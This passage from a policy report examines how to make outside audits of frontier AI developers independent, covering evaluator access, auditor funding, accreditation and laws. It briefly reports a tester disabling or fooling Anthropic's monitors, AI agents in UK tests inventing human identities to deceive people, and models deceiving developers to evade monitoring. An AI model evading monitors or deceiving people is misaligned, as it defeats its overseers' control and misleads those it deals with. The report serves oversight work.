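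Apollo's agreement also lets it publish information from conversations with employees only if it has independent evidence or an attestation, which is a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the information. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's log and publish that. If there is no log, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI may decline, but Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

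This rule protects OpenAI from reports based on rumour or misunderstanding. It is less reasonable when only OpenAI can confirm something damaging. A deadline for each answer would help, as would requiring OpenAI to give its reasons when it declines.

Another restriction may prevent some conversations entirely. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who thinks a manager has ignored a safety warning is unlikely to raise it under those terms. Apollo can ask to talk to people not on the list, but it has to know whom to ask for.

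The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models creates another gap, because the public may not learn of a serious problem in such a model unless OpenAI announces it. Transluce will have access to at least one of these models. Companies can use them for months before the public learns they exist, and Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise during that period. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so someone outside management will read them. The agreement could allow publication once the model is released, or after six months if it has not been released by then.

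### Whether the pilots keep the pledge

Transluce states that its access in its pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo did not consider the terms of its own pilot good enough for a credible embedded evaluation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

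The dispute grew in December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work to part of one model's training. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI described the pilot as including models, training records, monitoring information and help from staff. If Meinke is right, Apollo could probably say something about whether that training rewarded subversion, but much less about internal use, the subject of its third claim.

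OpenAI gives several reasons for starting with limits. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said these assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce's agreement also lets OpenAI screen the evaluators for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

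Some of these reasons are sound. An evaluator who also works with a rival could unintentionally pass on a design idea, and the theft of an evaluator's laptop could expose an unreleased model. Slack also contains product plans and personal messages unrelated to safety. But these concerns don't justify barring evaluators from all of Slack. OpenAI could let them search the channels of the teams under assessment, on company computers, and keep a record of what they read.

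The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Altman pledged employee-like access when there were no standards for it either, and the AI Evaluator Forum had already published minimum terms that a contract could use. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the November agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose capable assessors.

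The evaluators respond to critics that they can disclose the limits of their checks. Apollo Research calls its right to do so "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI therefore can't present a narrow check as clearing the whole company without being publicly contradicted. It also has a reason to grant more requests, because refusals will appear in the report. But disclosure cannot replace missing evidence. If Apollo never sees the relevant records of internal use, saying so will not settle the third claim.

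### What Anthropic and the other companies have done

METR tried some of these methods before the September pledges. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that their answers included non-public information. For the same report, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a model could escape the company's control, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

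Evaluators can repeat a questionnaire at several companies with little effort, and identical questions make the answers easier to compare. However, the companies write the answers, and the evaluators have to take much of them on trust. The tester at Anthropic had less time than Transluce will have at OpenAI but could attack the defences directly. A good assessment would begin with the questionnaire and then test the most important answers on site.

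In November METR also published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its model development. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build stronger AI on its own. The finding came from studying how a company works as well as how its model performs, which supports the case for auditing companies from the inside. But one report on one subject does not show that evaluators at Anthropic have the same access as employees.

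### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. An evaluator can use it to negotiate a contract, and then to report which conditions the company met. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. The Forum says early uses of the standard include METR's May report, a mental health evaluation by Transluce, and the principles of SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks.

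The Forum's September open letter, which has more than 100 signatories, applies the same idea to embedded evaluators. It cites AEF-1 as one example of how to standardise such conditions. The next table compares the letter's five conditions with OpenAI's published terms for Transluce.

| The letter's condition | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control their reports | Largely met: Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, subject to the two limits on publication |
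| Several organisations examine different risks | Met by the four agreements together |
| Evaluators can publish, with time-limited redactions for a few listed reasons | Partly met: OpenAI can request redaction of any "non-public information" |
| The company cannot retaliate over methods or findings | Transluce lists no such protection |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Not met |

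The letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI can ask for the redaction of "non-public information", a far broader category that could cover an embarrassing test result that threatens none of those interests. OpenAI can only request the redaction, and Transluce can take a disagreement as far as the board committee, but narrower grounds for redaction would prevent many disagreements.

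A company can retaliate against an auditor without suing it. OpenAI cannot withhold a fee from Transluce, but it can offer less access in 2027 or choose another group. The letter asks for funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering. That protects an evaluator's income but not its access, so a company should also commit to the next assessment before reading the results of the current one.

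The letter's signatories include the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from Transluce and METR. Evaluators have an obvious interest in getting more access, but the letter's demands on independence and disclosure also bind them, so it isn't purely self-serving.

### Terms to negotiate, in order of importance

Evaluators rarely get everything they ask for. The terms at the top of this list are the ones to insist on, because without them the public may learn little from even a thorough assessment.

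1. **The right to publish the conclusions and the limits.** The company has no veto, and the evaluator may describe every refusal, redaction and change of scope. This right should survive if the company ends the work early.
2. **Access tied to a named job.** The contract lists the systems, records and models available to, say, a senior member of the internal risk team. It allows the evaluator to query the models concerned, and sets a deadline of perhaps two working days for decisions on further requests.
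3. **A scope that can grow.** The parties agree on the claims to test, but the evaluator chooses the methods and may follow evidence into another team or training run. If the company objects, the report names the question it left open.
4. **Narrow grounds for redaction.** The contract lists the permitted reasons and gives the company ten working days to identify passages. If a security flaw needs longer to repair, only the details of that flaw should wait.
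5. **Private conversations with staff.** Employees may approach the evaluator without telling a manager, and the company promises not to discipline anyone for answering in good faith. The contract should specify what employees may share, so that nobody has to guess whether an honest answer breaks a confidentiality agreement. Attestation requests need a deadline too.
6. **A route past the management.** The evaluator can take an urgent danger or a dispute directly to the board. For disputes over redaction, the contract should name an outside person who makes the final decision, because a committee of the company's own foundation is not fully independent.
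7. **A date for publishing results on unreleased models.** The board receives them at once, and the public receives them when the model comes out or after a fixed period.
8. **Enough time, and a second visit.** A six-week pilot can test the arrangements, but checks on monitoring and internal use need to continue as the systems change. The company should commit to the next assessment before seeing the first report.
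9. **Compute that the company cannot use as leverage.** The contract states an amount in tokens or GPU-hours, with a reserve for repeating surprising results, and forbids the company to read or train on the evaluator's private tests.
10. **Rules on staff and conflicts of interest.** The company may reject an evaluator for a stated security reason or a real conflict, but not for past criticism. Both sides disclose any payments and other business between them, and agree how long an evaluator must wait before taking a job at the company.

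## Training, accrediting and paying auditors so that they stay independent

Good contract terms only help if a qualified auditor is available and can risk displeasing the company. Few people have the skills. Some of them have worked for the companies they would audit, and others share offices or donors with people connected to those companies.

### How many auditors there are and how many the work needs

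Small nonprofits do much of the outside assessment of frontier AI. METR has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). An AI-written charity profile, Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, puts METR's 2025 operating budget at $8.2 million. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

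AVERI, which Brundage co-founded in 2025, started with seven people. It develops standards and tools for auditors, including BenchRisk, which rates the quality of AI tests. An auditor could apply BenchRisk to a company's private tests and report how good they are without revealing the questions. By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, according to Fortune. The full $13 million comes to about $464,000 per person per year.

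Commercial firms have more people. Anthropic works with the consultancy Accenture as well as METR and SecureBio, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI complains that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes insecure code.

The number of auditors the field needs depends on how thorough the audits are. The table compares a lighter programme with a fuller one. In the lighter programme, each developer gets four reviews a year, each taking six people two months. In the fuller one, each developer has four permanent teams of six, one for each risk category that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. The team size comes from Apollo's OpenAI pilot, and the costs use AVERI's figure per person.

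| Programme | Auditors for six developers | Cost a year | Auditors for 15 developers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four short reviews a year | 24 | $11 million | 60 | $28 million |
| Four permanent teams | 144 | $67 million | 360 | $167 million |

The six developers are those that have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Existing auditors could probably cover the lighter programme for all six if they gave up most of their research. METR published at least seven assessments between March and November 2026, but five of them concerned Anthropic alone. The fuller programme needs nearly six times as many auditors as the 25 technical staff METR names on its website. Managers, lawyers and security staff might add a quarter to that number, bringing the total to 180 people and $84 million a year.

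Gyges argues that 35 people cannot check a company with thousands of employees. Headcount is a crude measure, because auditors work from samples. The METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A small team can find a serious flaw, but it cannot establish that there are no others. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand.

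Money alone will not produce these auditors quickly. METR's $71 million would pay 144 auditors for about a year, but its founder, Barnes, writes in *Quick takes* that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff and that fundraising partly limits whom it can recruit. Brundage suggests building teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities, which would help because few people know both AI testing and corporate governance.

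### Ties between evaluators and companies

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

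*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. Many of the charities belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Bak-Coleman found that people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if an evaluator of oil companies had similar backers.

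The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving illustrates the problem. Gyges reports that Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic and that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026. Epoch AI does not audit companies, but many people rely on its estimates of companies' computing power.

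To avoid conflicts of interest, METR accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers. Barnes described its earlier policy as allowing donations from employees other than senior decision-makers, up to half of METR's funding. AVERI still accepts money from non-executive employees, though Brundage says that no donor provides most of its funding. Five AI companies have also offered AVERI credits for their models.

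A map of connections can't prove that any particular finding was biased. METR has also published a finding that Anthropic may not have welcomed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Bak-Coleman is also concerned with public trust, which one critical report cannot secure. He cites a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. The outsider probably would if the assessor were married to a director of the audited company, however honest the assessor was. An evaluator can avoid that problem by assigning someone else, but shared donors are harder to avoid because they affect the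 whole organisation.

### Who should pay

Each source of money gives the auditor a different reason to be lenient or leaves someone else able to stop the work.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company that creates the risk bears the cost | A critical auditor may lose the client |
| All developers, through a pooled levy | No company controls its own auditor's fee | Someone has to collect the money and distribute it fairly |
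| Government | Public money can come with legal powers | Ministers can cut the budget or change its purpose |
| Philanthropy | The auditor needs no fee from the company | A few donors fund much of the field |
| Insurers | An insurer loses money if the audit misses an insured danger | Its interest stops at the policy limit |

Credit ratings show why it is risky for companies to pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required clients to pay for ratings upfront, so that they could not withhold the fee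 after a poor rating. An AI auditor can also demand payment upfront, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year.

A pooled levy separates paying for audits from choosing the auditor. If the fuller programme costs $84 million a year, six developers would pay an average of $14 million each. That is about 0.03 per cent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Smaller developers would pay less if the bill were divided in proportion to each company's compute. The levy would have to be compulsory, or a company could stop paying after a report it disliked.

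Philanthropy is the easiest source of funding to start with, and it has let METR work without fees. But METR still accepts free tokens, which Gyges estimates are worth millions of dollars. An evaluator can depend less on any one donor by capping each donor's share of its funding, but this does little if several donors made their money from the same companies.

Insurers could make audits a condition of cover, both for AI developers and for businesses that rely on AI. An insurer that expects to pay for an accident has good reason to want an accurate audit. But if a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it may give too little weight to the worst risks. Insurers also have ties to the evaluators. The AI Underwriting Company has donated to AVERI, and one of the company's co-founders, Rajiv Dattani, sits on METR's board.

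### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to choose and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and sends a report to the state regulator. Before the experiment, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors evidently did not take them.

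Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
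3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability of such a back-check but not which readings the agency would repeat.
4. In the second year, auditors were paid partly according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the agency also made unannounced checks at a sample of them, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

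Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the legal limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low ones. Reported pollution was on average 0.30 standard deviations below the back-check readings. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.)

The new system lowered the rate of false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. It raised reported pollution by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations relative to the back-checks, closing at least half of the gap between the two. About six months after the last audit visits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most.

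Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the new system's four parts because every plant in it got all of them, but they found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped.

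### How far the result carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment supports changing auditors' incentives before trying to judge their character. The auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed, and disclosure forms and promises of integrity leave those incentives as they are. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from factory pollution in important ways.

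For AI evaluators that take no fee, random assignment would probably matter more than central payment. METR does not need Anthropic's money, but Anthropic still decides whether to give it access. A company that chooses its evaluators can favour those whose methods or conclusions it expects to like. An outside body could instead pick an evaluator at random from the groups qualified to study a particular risk.

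However, random assignment requires several qualified groups for each kind of risk. Sending a biology specialist to look for sabotage by AI agents would be a waste of time. If only one group has the necessary skill, it will be chosen every time, so a shortage of auditors also weakens their independence.

Back-checks could work well for AI tests that another team can repeat. The developer would have to preserve the exact model, along with its tools and filters, because a later version may behave differently. Suppose an overseer has a 20 per cent chance of back-checking each finding. An auditor who falsifies five findings then has a 67 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked, and an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 per cent chance.

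Judgements about a company's governance are harder to check this way. Two careful auditors could read the same emails and disagree about whether managers took a warning seriously. If their pay depended on agreement, each might write what they expected the other to write. Accuracy payments should therefore cover only repeatable measurements, and the overseer should investigate other disagreements without automatically cutting anyone's pay.

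The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce in AI auditing. Gujarat's regulator can close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More truthful reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants a strong reason to improve. An honest AI audit could have less effect if no authority can act on it and customers ignore it.

### Accreditation and cooling-off periods

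Gujarat already had accreditation, or formal permission to carry out audits. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught cheating could lose certification. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting, because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

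An AI accreditation scheme should start with rules for auditors' conduct, such as keeping complete records, disclosing conflicts of interest and protecting confidential material. It is too early to prescribe detailed methods for every risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A scheme that approved today's methods could reward auditors for using tests that models have learned to pass.

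Examiners could set a practical exam using models with planted flaws, like those in *AuditBench*, and score how many flaws each candidate finds and how many false alarms they raise. The flaws should change every year, since a published exam would soon measure preparation more than skill.

**Security** should be part of accreditation because auditors may hold information that a company's rivals would like to steal. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An accreditor could require auditors to have outsiders test their systems every year by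 trying to break in, and to report incidents promptly.

Rules on auditors' other business are just as important. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and to accept no payment that depends on the findings. A consultancy that sells AI services would have to show that it meets the first condition. Apollo Research also promotes its own monitoring product, Watcher, so if it found a company's monitors inadequate, it should not be free to sell that company a replacement. US law similarly restricts the other services that financial auditors may sell to their audit clients.

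A cooling-off period is the time someone must wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. US rules for financial audits generally require a one-year wait before a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client. AI auditing needs a rule for moves in both directions, but a ban on everyone who has recently worked at an AI company would exclude many of the best candidates. A narrower rule could bar former Anthropic employees from assessing Anthropic for two years after leaving, but allow them to assess Google. They should also sell any Anthropic shares, because waiting doesn't remove that financial interest.

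A one-year wait may be enough for moves in the other direction. If no other post is available, the auditor's employer could pay part of the salary during the wait. Without this pay, the rule would make audit work less attractive to people who already earn less than they could at a developer.

### A body that audits the auditors

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This nonprofit decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. Brundage proposes a similar body for AI. It would answer to the government but could pay more than a government agency, which would help it recruit experts. It could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation. AVERI plans to do some of this work, using persuasion because it has no formal powers.

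The lighter programme for six developers would involve 24 reviews a year. An overseer that inspected a fifth of them would redo about five. It could choose some at random and others because of a complaint, and publish what it found. A small permanent staff could handle this with help from specialists from a group that had not taken part in the original review.

Regular rotation is another option. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Rotation prevents an auditor from depending on one client for decades, but it also loses knowledge of the company's systems, which an AI auditor may need months to acquire. Changing half the team every two years would keep some of that knowledge. It would also bring in people without ties to the company's staff, reducing the risk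 of the friendships between evaluators and employees that Krywko's sources expect when auditors work inside a company.

The cost of accreditation can shut out the groups most likely to criticise AI companies. If complying cost $200,000 a year, it would take about 2.4 per cent of METR's 2025 budget, but a fifth of the budget of a group with $1 million a year. Large consultancies could easily afford it, but they may have the most business to lose by criticising the companies.

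Vague standards also make it easier to reject auditors unfairly. A company could call a critic a security threat, and an official who distrusts effective altruism could declare METR unfit to be an auditor. The overseer should publish its reasons for rejecting anyone and allow an appeal to an outside panel. No developer should sit on the overseer's board or choose its members. Accreditation fees should rise with an auditor's income, and groups that only query public models should face lighter requirements than those that handle unreleased ones. Nobody should need accreditation to publish research.

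### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ public servants to test AI systems. Both were called AI safety institutes until 2025. A government institute doesn't need fees from AI companies, can receive classified information and can advise ministers directly. Some government institutes also work with or fund outside evaluators. The UK institute is one of METR's donors, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

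A publicly owned institute does not automatically have legal powers. If it depends on voluntary agreements, it can test only what a company offers. The Trump administration prefers industry to police itself, as Curi reports, so CAISI's influence may depend heavily on whether companies want its approval.

An institute with good access can still face political pressure. The UK government wants investment from the companies its institute tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to supply the country's planned biosecurity lab. A minister might hesitate to publish a damaging report about a company while negotiating with it. Parliament could reduce this pressure by giving the institute a fixed budget for several years and a legal right to publish without a minister's consent.

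The British and American institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which governments set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The members have run joint tests of models in several languages and of AI agents. Such tests can show whether different institutes get the same result.

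The NAAIMES network completed its first best-practice guidance around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests. It recommends checking automated graders against human judgements and avoiding tests on which all the leading models score too well to be told apart. It does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, testing how likely a model is to misbehave, or studying how much a model helps a person do something harmful.

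The guidance could therefore make basic test results easier to compare, but it cannot serve as a standard for a full audit. Members have begun to discuss harder questions. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. France's institute recommends starting with tests that need few resources and asking what decision the results could change. This would suit evaluators with little computing power, but when the possible harm is severe, they may need to keep testing even if the first tests find nothing.

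Public institutes need outside checks too. AI agents in the UK institute's own cybersecurity tests created false human identities and used them to try to trick people, as Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*. A government tester should follow the same containment and reporting rules as a private one.

These institutes would be well suited to doing the back-checks in a system like Gujarat's. They have technical staff, and repeating a fraction of private audits would take fewer people than auditing every developer themselves. But the UK institute should not back-check METR while it funds METR, so it would have to exchange cases with an institute in another country or end the funding.

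### Testing without an invitation

Some outsiders test AI systems without asking the developer. They need no contract and can study problems the company would prefer to ignore. But a company's terms of use may forbid attempts to produce harmful content. A researcher who sends 2,000 dangerous requests to see how many a model refuses may look like an attacker, and the company may close their account or threaten legal action.

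*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies protect researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue them; under a technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that work. Because a company may be tempted to approve only friendly researchers, the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could approve them, or that researchers could appeal against a suspension.

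A workshop in October 2024 supported this approach, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, one of its organisers. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that software security has established procedures for disclosing flaws, while his own work on AI flaws was much more ad hoc. If a weakness affects a model that hundreds of other companies use in their products, it is unclear whether the researcher should tell only the developer or those companies as well. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework for reporting such flaws that includes a process for settling disputes.

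A safe harbour has to exclude some behaviour, or criminals could use it as an excuse. A researcher should register the project beforehand, avoid real people's data and stop if a test reaches someone else's computer. The researcher should report serious flaws to the developer before publication, and may publish after a set deadline. The safe harbour would still not protect anyone from prosecutors or from lawsuits by other parties, so full legal protection needs legislation.

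Invited auditors also need protection. Brundage wants a legal safe harbour for auditors whose findings companies dislike. It should cover honest mistakes made despite reasonable care, but not invented evidence. Without those limits, auditors would have little reason to check a damaging finding before publishing it.

Uninvited testing works best as a check on the official auditors. If an independent researcher finds a common failure that an audit missed, the overseer has a good reason to inspect that audit. Uninvited testing cannot replace audits, because the testers usually have only black-box access to public models.

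### University posts and training

Universities could train new auditors, so that not all of them have to be hired away from existing evaluators. If the field had 144 auditors and a fifth left each year, it would need about 29 replacements a year to stay the same size. A two-year programme with 30 places a year would have 60 people in training at any time. Assuming $150,000 per person per year for pay, teaching and computing time, it would cost $9 million a year, slightly more than METR's operating budget in 2025.

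The trainees should include lawyers and auditors as well as AI specialists, as Rumman Chowdhury said at the 2024 workshop, which her organisation Humane Intelligence helped to run. They could spend their first year repeating published evaluations and learning to examine company records. Automated tests are a reasonable starting point, since NAAIMES expects new evaluators to run them first. In the second year, each trainee could join a real audit under supervision, with access limited to what the task requires.

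Permanent university posts would help keep experienced auditors. A professor can criticise a company without losing a client, and a university can give an auditor work between assignments. Pay is the main obstacle. Based on Klyman and colleagues' figures, raising an average professor's pay to that of a company research scientist would cost $222,000 a year, or about $4.4 million a year for twenty posts. A smaller supplement might be enough for people who value the freedom to publish.

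Joint posts could combine two days a week of teaching and research with three days at an audit organisation. The contract should let the academic publish general methods but not company secrets. Promotion committees should give credit for audit reports even when confidentiality limits what members can read. Otherwise early-career researchers would have to choose between useful audit work and the papers they need to keep their jobs.

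University auditors have conflicts of interest too. BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London expect to use computing time from Nvidia, so their staff would be poor choices to audit Nvidia. Universities should fund auditing posts from dedicated public money or an endowment, and publish any funding, free computing or consulting work that their auditors receive from AI companies.

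## Making audits a duty through laws and voluntary commitments

Qualified, independent auditors are of little use if developers can turn them away. As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits, and that requirement doesn't start until 2028. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors, but they face no penalty if they don't. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models. In the European Union, a voluntary code calls for developers to have outsiders test the riskiest models.

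The table compares these laws, promises and proposals. A large frontier developer is, roughly, a company that trains very large models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Measure | Status | Who faces the check | Who carries it out | How often | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | An outside auditor or evaluator | Not stated | A committee of the company's board | No penalty |
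| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | A third party that the developer hires | Yearly | The state and the public, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | The developer itself | With each new model | The public sees the developer's summary | Fines of up to $1 million |
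| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The developer itself | With each new model | The public sees the developer's summary | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Law, but voluntary for developers | Companies that choose it | Private verifiers approved by the state | The company decides | No rule | No penalty |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | The developer, plus outsiders under the code | For each model, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
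| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers of advanced models | Private verifiers | Unclear | Unclear | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers of advanced models | Private verifiers | Before release | The new federal regulator | No approval, no release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers of advanced models | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or public use | The government | The commerce secretary could block release |

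### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not. The two-page text contains four commitments, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
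2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirement, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

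The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to several with the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Stan, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting with the task force "adds heft" to the accord. The deadlines at least let outsiders see which companies miss them.

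But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no date for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing one, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover. The auditors are also due a month before the standards they would need to audit against, which the companies write themselves.

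The phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows narrow work. OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord. A company could also hire a consultancy to review a few documents, and the published terms do not require it to tell the public or the government what the review found. In January, a reader who wants to know whether a company has kept its promise can check the auditor's name, the scope of the work, the date of the report and whether the auditor is allowed to publish it.

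The administration's other safety measures are similarly informal. In August it finished a framework for vetting models before release, but it shared the details only with a select group of companies, which can choose whether to take part (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company has followed the framework. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

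### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law does not require an audit. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they can lawfully report that none were.

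The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Illinois uses the same one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, for example when a model helps to cause a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage.
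- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

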